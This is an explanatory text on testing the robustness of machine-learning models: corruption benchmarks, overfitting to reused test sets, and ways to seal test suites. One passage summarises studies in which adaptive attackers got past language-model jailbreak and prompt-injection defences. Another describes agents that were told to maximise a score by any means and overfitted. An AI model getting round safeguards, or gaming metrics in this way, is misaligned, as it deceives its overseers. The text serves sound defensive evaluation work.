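Default augmentation had almost the same error on both benchmarks, but this is partly by design. The new suite might still be harder for any model that is better than the baseline. Mintun and colleagues therefore tested five models whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation, such as a different architecture or a much larger training set.

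| Model | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-$\bar C$ error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, trained first on Instagram photographs | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student training | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| ViT-S, a transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 |

Three did better on the new suite and two did slightly worse, by at most 1.1 points. All seven augmentation methods did worse. Noisy Student training also uses augmentation, so the control isn't perfect, but these results would be hard to explain if the new suite were harder for every good model.

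Resemblance doesn't explain every loss either. Stylized-ImageNet lost two thirds of its improvement, although its painted images look unlike any corruption in either suite. Mintun and colleagues suggest that training on it mainly helps with corruptions that affect fine detail, and that the new suite has fewer of these.

### How much of the improvement survived

Augmentation can also help with corruptions that don't resemble the training data. AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of their improvement on corruptions that Mintun and colleagues had chosen to be unfamiliar. Together they lowered the error on these corruptions by 9.4 points, a large benefit for anyone whose images are corrupted in unexpected ways.

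The likely reason is that a scheme with many different edits has more chances to produce something close to a corruption that nobody planned for. This fits the weak result for Patch Gaussian, which makes only one kind of change.

The exact shares depend heavily on the ten corruptions in the new suite. All the methods did much better on one called blue noise sample, which resembles ImageNet-C's impulse noise, a similarity the distance measure did not capture. AutoAugment also did well on the checkerboard corruption, perhaps because its geometric edits leave empty areas in the image. Without these two corruptions, AutoAugment's error is 57.3% and the baseline's is 57.4%, so nearly all of its apparent 65% share disappears. AugMix still improves on the baseline by 3.1 points.

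A team should check the error on each corruption in a new suite as well as the average. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error by 31 points on one wave pattern but by only about two on one sparkle effect.

ImageNet-C comes with four spare corruptions that could be used instead of a new suite, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the original 15 to test generalization. For example, speckle noise is a fourth kind of pixel noise, and Gaussian blur is another blur. *BIRD* (2025), a method for passing robustness from one model to another, trains the first model on the 15 main corruptions and tests the second on the four spare ones. A good result shows that the robustness extends to corruptions similar to those used in training, which is a weaker claim than general robustness.

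### What the REVa and AR2 scores measure

REVa and AR2 go further than training with near copies, because they use corruption functions from the same benchmark that is used to score them. REVa adds the worst corruption from each family to AugMix's edits, and AR2 trains a network to keep its attention on the same part of an image when the image is corrupted. Both papers disclose the overlap, in line with ImageNet-C's rule. But both compare their results with AugMix, which excludes the benchmark's corruptions, so a better score doesn't show that the method is better at producing general robustness.

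Nuhu and colleagues trained REVa on four of the 15 corruptions, so the average error includes both corruptions used in training and new ones. For the ResNet-18, adding the four corruptions lowered the average error by 7.8 points. The same average would result if the error fell by 29 points on those four and didn't change on the other 11. Reporting the error on the 11 separately would take no extra work and would show how much, if at all, the model improved on corruptions it wasn't trained on.

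AllConvNet's improvement on all 11 of the other corruptions in CIFAR-10-C is evidence of generalization, but some of those corruptions are similar to ones used in training, as shot noise is to Gaussian noise. All the corruptions in the comparison came from the standard 15, so the results don't show how much of the improvement would remain on a suite like ImageNet-$\bar C$.

AR2's headline score is a weaker test of general robustness, because Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of 15 networks, each tested only on the corruption it was trained on. Only the severity was unfamiliar, since the test included levels that the training did not.

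The score is still a useful estimate of how accurate a network could be if the team knew the corruption in advance. It shows that the corrupted images contain enough information for much better accuracy, and that this kind of training can make the network use it. If a factory camera always produces the same blur, a network trained on images with that blur might improve as much as the score suggests.

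AR2's transfer matrix is better evidence about corruptions the network was not trained on. On CIFAR-10-C, many of the errors on these corruptions fell by more than 20 points. Zhang and colleagues could compare AR2 more fairly with AugMix by averaging each network's results over the 14 corruptions it was not trained on. They acknowledge that AR2 needs representative examples of a corruption and may not help with unseen ones.

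### Near copies that nobody added on purpose

A team can train on near copies of the test's transformations without intending to. Many current vision models learn from huge collections of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests these models on unfamiliar corruptions.

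The LAION-C paper gives three arguments that its new benchmark is less familiar than ImageNet-C to models trained on web images. First, a search of LAION, a widely used web collection, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up similar pictures. Second, by a standard distance between the image features of two collections, ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, and LAION-C was about 70. Third, models score much lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because a test can be harder without being less familiar.

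LAION-C uses six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers. To check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on more than 336,000 training images with the same distortions.

| Test images | Before fine-tuning: accuracy (%) | After fine-tuning: accuracy (%) |
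|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitches | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Light and dark squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the six distortions from 57% to 88%, with almost no loss on undistorted images. Li and colleagues treat this gain as a measure of how much information the distortions leave in the image, rather than as a successful repair. They suspect that the fine-tuned model relies on cues people wouldn't use, and they ask others not to train on the benchmark except for analysis.

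The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on the new distortions, which the models had probably never seen. Some of the recent improvement in robustness therefore seems to come from more than familiarity with the test.

### Fixed lists of attacks

A list of known attacks has the same weakness as a list of known corruptions, as REVa's attack results illustrate. Nuhu and colleagues trained their networks against PGD, a standard attack that follows the model's gradient to find harmful pixel changes. They then tested the networks on six attacks, including PGD and several closely related ones.

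The repaired AllConvNet misclassified 8.3% of the PGD images, compared with 6.3% of clean images. This gap is suspiciously small, because networks trained against PGD usually make far more mistakes when PGD is run on them again. Nuhu and colleagues describe the attacked images as data sets made from the test images. If they made each set once and used it for every model, the repaired networks were never tested against an attack designed for them.

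For language models, a fixed test consists of prompts written before the defence existed. An *adaptive* attacker studies how the defence responds and changes the attack to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of test on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

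Defences that trained a model on examples of known attacks also failed. Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern in earlier work on images, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not generalize. Training generalized only when it kept searching for new attacks against the current version of the model, and even then it protected only against the kinds of attack included in the search. OpenAI's small controlled experiment with GPT-Red, its learning attacker, is consistent with these findings.

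The 90% figure applies to a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers a large computing budget and chose the approach they thought most likely to work against each defence. They also tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that several defences had been tested against only some of the known attacks, or against no adaptive ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), fixed attacks rarely succeeded against some defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time. The adaptive test used only 40 cases, which the researchers had selected because they were vulnerable, so 50% is not an estimate for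 the whole benchmark, but it is still far too high for a defence that stopped almost all the fixed attacks.

Overfitting to a fixed list is more serious for attacks than for corruptions, because attackers look for whatever the training left out. Thick fog doesn't become more common because a carmaker trained only on light fog. A low success rate on a fixed list of attacks does show that those attacks, which anyone could copy, mostly no longer work. But to measure how well a repaired model resists new attacks, a team has to run a fresh search against it. Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5, which looked far safer against replayed attacks than against new ones.

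### From artificial corruptions to real photographs

For a deployed classifier, the most useful unfamiliar test is usually a set of real photographs. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 1,000 blurry pictures from Flickr. They found that every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C, including larger models, more training data and augmentation, also helped on the blurry pictures.

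They also tested pictures of ImageNet objects in other forms, such as paintings, toys and embroidery. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 63.9%. Training with speckle noise lowered it to 62.1%, AugMix to 58.9%, and AugMix with DeepAugment to 53.2%. As on ImageNet-$\bar C$, the more varied augmentation helped more than a single kind of noise.

But augmentation hardly helped when the change had little to do with texture or image quality. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to recognise types of shop from pictures taken in North America, then tested them on shops in France. The error roughly doubled for every method, to 56.7% with ordinary training, 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. French shopfronts look different from American ones, and blurring or recolouring the training images would not teach a model that difference.

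Retraining on artificial images can also help with real ones. *CNS-Bench* (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet images and generated images in which conditions changed gradually. Accuracy improved on a separate set of real photographs taken under changed conditions, with no significant loss on ImageNet. This is stronger evidence that retraining fixed a weakness than a better score on more generated images would be.

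Some artificial corruptions are more reliable than others. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel in street scenes, having trained them all on the same street pictures. They compared each model's scores on the 15 standard corruptions with its scores on real pictures taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

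| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that artificial corruptions can replace real pictures when comparing models. This may be reasonable for a rough overall ranking, but not for a single type of weather. Scores in artificial fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog (a correlation of 0.349). Scores in artificial frost predicted scores in real fog better than scores in artificial fog did.

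The study compared different models and didn't retrain any on the corruptions. Retraining could weaken the connection further, because a model can learn features of artificial fog that real fog doesn't have. The carmaker should therefore test the old and new versions of its classifier on photographs of real fog before it considers the weakness fixed.

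## Reusing one test suite over many rounds of improvement

The carmaker will probably run its sweep dozens of times, at least once per round of repair. Even if it never trains on a test image, each score influences what the team tries next, so information about the test set gradually gets into the model. The scores then become too high, which is called *adaptive overfitting*.

### Scoring well by guessing

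Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine-learning competitions that shows how large the effect can be. Competitors submit labels for a test set whose correct labels are hidden, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Suppose the test has 10,000 items with two possible labels. The attacker takes three steps:

1. Submit 400 lists of random labels. Each scores about 50%, give or take half a point.
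2. Discard the lists that scored below 50%.
3. For each item, choose the label that most of the remaining lists gave, and submit the result.

About 200 lists remain, and by luck each is right on about 50.4% of the items. The majority vote adds up these small advantages, so the final list scores about 54.5%. The attacker can do better by keeping the low-scoring lists and reversing their labels, since a list that is 49.6% right becomes 50.4% right. The vote then uses all 400 lists, and the final list scores about 56%, though it would still be right only half the time on new items.

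With $k$ submissions and $n$ items, the expected score of the version that reverses labels is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this with the best score among $k$ random lists that the attacker wrote in advance and didn't combine.

| Submissions | Best of the fixed lists (%) | Majority vote using the scores (%) |
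|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| 400 | 51.5 | 56.3 |
| 1,600 | 51.7 | 62.5 |
| 10,000 | 51.9 | 78.8 |

With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the error is proportional to $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ if the list of submissions is fixed in advance. If the list depends on earlier scores, the error can be proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Keeping the error the same while going from 400 submissions to 1,600 therefore requires about a quarter more test items for a fixed list, and can require four times as many for one that depends on earlier scores.

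Rounding the scores helps only if the rounding is coarse, because the attack works as long as each score is accurate to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one percentage point here.

In practice, a team may try many small changes to its training, keep every change that raised the test score, and combine them. Some of those changes will have helped only by luck, and combining them adds up the lucky gains, just as it does with random labels.

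### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that publishes a new score only when a model beats the best so far by a margin of $\eta$.

1. The Ladder calculates the new model's error on the hidden test set.
2. If this is lower than the published best by more than $\eta$, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publishes it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, the Ladder shows the old best again.

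Suppose $\eta$ is one percentage point and the best published error in fog is 16%. A new version with an error of 15.4% leaves the board unchanged. A version with an error of 14.7% changes the published error to 15%, and the next version has to get below 14% to change it again.

This limits how much a team can learn from the test, because the published error can fall only about $1/\eta$ times. The whole history of answers can therefore be described in a small number of bits, $b$. There are at most $2^b$ such histories, so the correction used for many fixed models can also cover every model these histories could lead to. The Ladder's error is at most of order $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, which hardly grows with the number of submissions, $k$.

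Blum and Hardt tried the guessing attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels. Scores on an ordinary leaderboard became steadily more inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance. This version of the Ladder sets the required improvement automatically from the standard error of the paired difference between two models. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on the contest website Kaggle, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

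The Ladder has weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that its guarantee requires about a million items to keep the error within one percentage point, though the true requirement may be lower. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that adds one input variable at a time and keeps each one that makes the published score jump. The researchers had shuffled the labels so that no variable could really help, but the attack still selected ten that matched the public test set by chance. A team that keeps every training change that makes the score jump is doing a similar search.

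### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed a method for checking many findings against the same held-out data. The analyst can study the training data freely but can reach the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as a new model's accuracy. Thresholdout calculates it on both the training data and the holdout.
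2. It compares the difference between the two with a threshold, such as 0.01, plus a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, Thresholdout returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two figures roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, Thresholdout returns the holdout figure with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

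The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single item can affect the answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of the holdout's size.

With the theorem's constants, the formal guarantee requires about 5.5 million holdout items, even with a budget of one, to answer 100 questions to within five percentage points with 95% confidence in all the answers. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than needed in practice, but few robustness tests have enough items to meet even a much weaker requirement.

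Thresholdout also works poorly for large image classifiers. They often fit their training images almost perfectly, so the gap between training and hidden scores would exceed the threshold on nearly every query and use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that another estimate can replace the training score. A team could use the score on its development suite, and Thresholdout would then reveal the hidden score only when the two differed by more than the threshold.

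Medical test sets are often small because labelling them is expensive. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops methods for reusing such test sets, motivated by the US Food and Drug Administration's interest in letting device makers update machine-learning software while keeping it safe and effective. It builds on graphical testing procedures, which include Holm's correction. These procedures divide the total allowance for false alarms, such as 5%, among the planned tests. When one test succeeds, its share goes to the others, so later updates are easier to approve if earlier ones pass.

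### Evidence that ordinary reuse does little harm

Heavy reuse of real test sets has usually done much less damage than the attacks show is possible. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original collection methods. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises the results: accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but models kept nearly the same ranking. If years of reuse had caused the fall, much of the apparent progress on the old tests should have disappeared on the new ones. Slight differences between the old and new images are a more likely cause.

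*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided that complication by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random, uses one part for the public leaderboard, and reveals scores on the other part only at the end. In the most popular competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores were close even after as many as 35,000 submissions. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four biggest competitions, the largest gaps were about one percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting.

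Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of a single round of tuning. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with random settings, then compared the version that scored best on validation data with the one that scored best on test data. On CIFAR-10, choosing by test score raised the average reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the architecture. It made no difference in 48% of those runs, nearly always because the same version scored best on both sets. On MRPC, a much smaller set of sentence pairs, the average increase was 1.0 to 1.6 points. The ranking of the eight architectures stayed the same on CIFAR-10, and only two adjacent architectures swapped places on MRPC.

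Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm to a ranking if everyone does it. This is less reassuring for a team checking a repair, because the team tunes only the new model on the test. On a small test, a real gain of one point could look like two. The experiment also covers one random search, in which no version depended on earlier scores, so it doesn't show how the error builds up over many rounds.

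AI agents now run such searches themselves. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave Claude agents eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, and let them improve their models over many attempts. Some agents saw a numerical score after each attempt, while others learned only whether they had beaten their best so far. On separate data, the agents with yes-or-no feedback did as well as those given scores, or slightly better, in all eight tasks.

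Bertran and colleagues argue that ordinary research overfits little because its successful strategies are simple. They had one agent summarise another agent's strategy in 32 tokens, or short pieces of text, then gave the summary to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original performance, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. When they instead gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents overfitted badly, and fresh agents couldn't reproduce those gains from a short summary.

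A team could try this on its own repairs by giving a colleague or an agent a short description of the new training method, without the test results, and checking whether the gain reappears.

### Many images but few transformations

These findings may not carry over to a corruption suite. The team usually wants to know how the model will handle corruptions outside the suite too, and ImageNet-C gives them a sample of only 15 corruptions to judge that from, even though it has 50,000 photographs.

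Suppose the gain from a repair varies between corruptions with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the 15 corruptions were a random sample of those that might occur in use, the average gain would have a standard error of $8/\sqrt{15}$, or about 2.1 points, however many photographs the team used. If the team tried ten equally good repairs and their errors were independent, the one that scored best would look about 3.2 points better than it really was. These figures are only a rough guide, because real suites aren't random samples and repairs tend to help with the same corruptions.

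The studies of reuse mostly tested whether models generalise to new items of the same kind. Kaggle's public and private items usually came from the same source, and Recht and colleagues tried to repeat the original collection process. Neither study tested models on a new kind of input, so neither conflicts with the finding that Patch Gaussian kept only 13% of its ImageNet-C improvement on dissimilar corruptions.

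One unusual Kaggle competition is a closer comparison. Its test set of about 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people, and its public and private scores differed substantially. Roelofs and colleagues do not count this difference as evidence of adaptive overfitting because the effective test set was so small. A suite with thousands of photographs and 15 corruptions may have a similar problem.

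The short-summary check wouldn't catch this either. A fresh agent could reproduce the whole gain in the test's fog from a summary as short as "Add fog at severity 3 to half the training images", but the gain might still disappear in real fog.

### The risk of detailed feedback

A robustness sweep also gives more information than a leaderboard with one score. Blum and Hardt suggested that ordinary reuse is often safe because people mainly respond when a model clearly beats the previous best, and so behave as if they were using the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection can fail when a benchmark measures several things at once.

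With one overall score, only a new record reveals anything. With separate scores for fog, noise and blur, many more versions can set some kind of record, because one may be best if fog matters most and another if noise does. Allouah and Duchi prove that if users can weight the criteria however they like, the number of test items needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. With only about $\log k$ criteria, that number is on the order of $\sqrt{k}$, compared with $\log k$ for a single score. The problem is much milder if users compare models on one criterion at a time.

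They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They chose two models and created thousands of systems that sent each question to one or the other at random. They then used feedback from the leaderboard to pick which systems to combine by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. The other showed a system's score on every task, unless an earlier system had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one.

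| Benchmark | Score error, overall / by task (points) | False winners, overall / by task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 / 6.4 | 56 / 93 |
| LiveBench | 7.2 / 10.5 | 76 / 88 |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 / 4.6 | 1 / 99 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.5 / 11.9 | 61 / 100 |

The score error is the 90th percentile over 250 trials. A false winner is a final system that ranked first against the real models on the reused questions but not on separate ones. Reporting scores by task made the attack more effective on all four benchmarks. But the attacker submitted at least 2,048 systems each time, far more than most teams would, and Allouah and Duchi don't know how often ordinary development causes this problem.

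They didn't test robustness suites, but a breakdown of results by corruption type is also feedback on many criteria. A team needs this breakdown to find weak spots, but it can use the breakdown from one suite and keep another suite for checking the result.

### Dividing 20 transformations between two suites

Teams usually create a sealed suite by setting aside some of the inputs. For robustness, the team also needs to set aside transformations, including whole families, so that it doesn't test only on near copies of what it used in training. The table shows one way the carmaker could divide 20 transformations from six families.

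| Family | Development suite | Sealed suite |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, impulse noise, glass blur | Shot noise |
| Blur | Defocus, motion | Zoom |
| Weather and haze | Fog, snow, low contrast | Frost |
| Light and colour | Darkness, glare | Colour cast |
| Compression and resolution | None | JPEG compression, pixelation, upsampling |
| Geometry | None | Elastic distortion, rotation, shear |

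The families should reflect how the transformations affect the model, which may not match their names. This is why glass blur is grouped with the noises and low contrast with fog. Laugros and colleagues' overlap score can help with the grouping.

The team also splits its 10,000 photographs into 6,000 for development and 4,000 sealed, and keeps every version of a photograph in the same set. It may train on the ten development transformations but not on the ten sealed ones or close copies of them.

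This arrangement makes diagnosis harder. The team can look for weaknesses in only 10 of the 20 transformations and four of the six families. If the classifier fails on low-resolution images, the team won't find out until the final check. Using 6,000 photographs instead of 10,000 also makes the standard error of each development score about 29% larger.

For this reason, the team shouldn't seal a condition that is both common and dangerous. The carmaker keeps fog and darkness in the development suite because it needs to find and fix failures in those conditions early. The sealed suite therefore provides less information about the conditions that matter most, so the team still needs sealed photographs of real fog and real darkness.

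Two sealed families also give only a coarse check. If the gain varied between families with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average gain over two families would have a standard error of 5.7 points. With that much error, a team could notice a repair that does serious harm elsewhere, but could not choose between two good repairs.

A team that can't accept this loss could seal one transformation from each family, leaving 14 for development. It could then look for weaknesses in all six families but would have no test on an unfamiliar family. It could also build new corruptions for the sealed suite, as Mintun and colleagues did for ImageNet-$\bar C$. This takes engineering time but doesn't reduce diagnostic coverage.

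### Reporting seen and unseen transformations separately

When the team opens the sealed suite, it should run both the old and new models and report the gain in each part separately. The accuracies below are invented.

| Transformations | Photographs | Old model (%) | New model (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten in the development suite | Development | 70 | 82 | 12 |
| The same ten | Sealed | 70 | 81 | 11 |
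| Four sealed, from familiar families | Sealed | 72 | 78 | 6 |
| Six from sealed families | Sealed | 68 | 69 | 1 |

The gain is only one point smaller on the sealed photographs, so the team has hardly overfitted to its development photographs. But the gain falls by almost half on new transformations from familiar families and nearly disappears on unfamiliar families. The repair therefore works for the conditions the team studied and partly for similar ones, with little sign of broader robustness. An average over all 20 transformations would not show these differences.

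The gains are more informative than the new model's scores because some transformations are harder than others. If the team tested only the new model and it scored 69% on the sealed families, they couldn't tell whether the repair had failed or those transformations had always been difficult.

### Limiting looks at the sealed suite

Someone outside the repair team should run the sealed suite and, until the final report, reveal only whether the model passed. Suppose the requirement is a minimum average accuracy over the sealed transformations. With 4,000 photographs, a single check of a model chosen in advance gives a margin of error of 2.1 points with 95% confidence, using the same general bound as Bertran and colleagues. After up to ten pass-or-fail checks, each of which may influence the next model, the margin is 3.6 points:

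$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2\,(2^{10}-1)/0.05\big)}{2\times 4000}} \approx 0.036$$

The $2^{10}-1$ is the number of models the team could submit across all possible sequences of earlier answers. The margin applies to new photographs under the same transformations, but not to new transformations. If the tester reveals the score for each corruption, the number of possible sequences becomes so large that this calculation no longer gives a useful margin.

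The team should therefore decide in advance how many checks it will make and what counts as a pass. One check per planned release is usually enough, since the development suite can guide the work between releases.

Access to the test items needs limits too. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately overfitted small language models to public test items and showed that they could score well on leaderboards without generalising. A public benchmark can be useful as a development suite but not as a sealed suite, which has to stay private.

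### Refreshing the attacks and replacing the suites

For a language model, the team can divide harmful requests and attack families in the same way. For example, it might study role-play and encoding attacks and hold out multi-turn attacks. Because real attackers adapt, the team also needs to search for new attacks in every round.

The team should report the success rates of the old and new attacks separately. A stronger search can make a model look worse even if the model has improved, so the team should also run the same search, with the same budget, against the previous version.

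Refreshing a test doesn't guarantee steady progress. Dynamic benchmarks alternate between training a model and collecting examples it gets wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress on them can stall after a few rounds. If the success rate of new attacks stops falling, the team may need to change its training method or add safeguards around the model instead of collecting more attacks.

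Once the team has studied the failures on the sealed transformations, it can move those transformations to the development suite and seal new ones. It should keep running the old tests, because later training can undo earlier repairs. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) proposes this kind of check for medical AI that is updated over time. Its retention measure is the updated model's performance on previous data sets, and a low value is a concern if those data still represent some of the device's intended patients.
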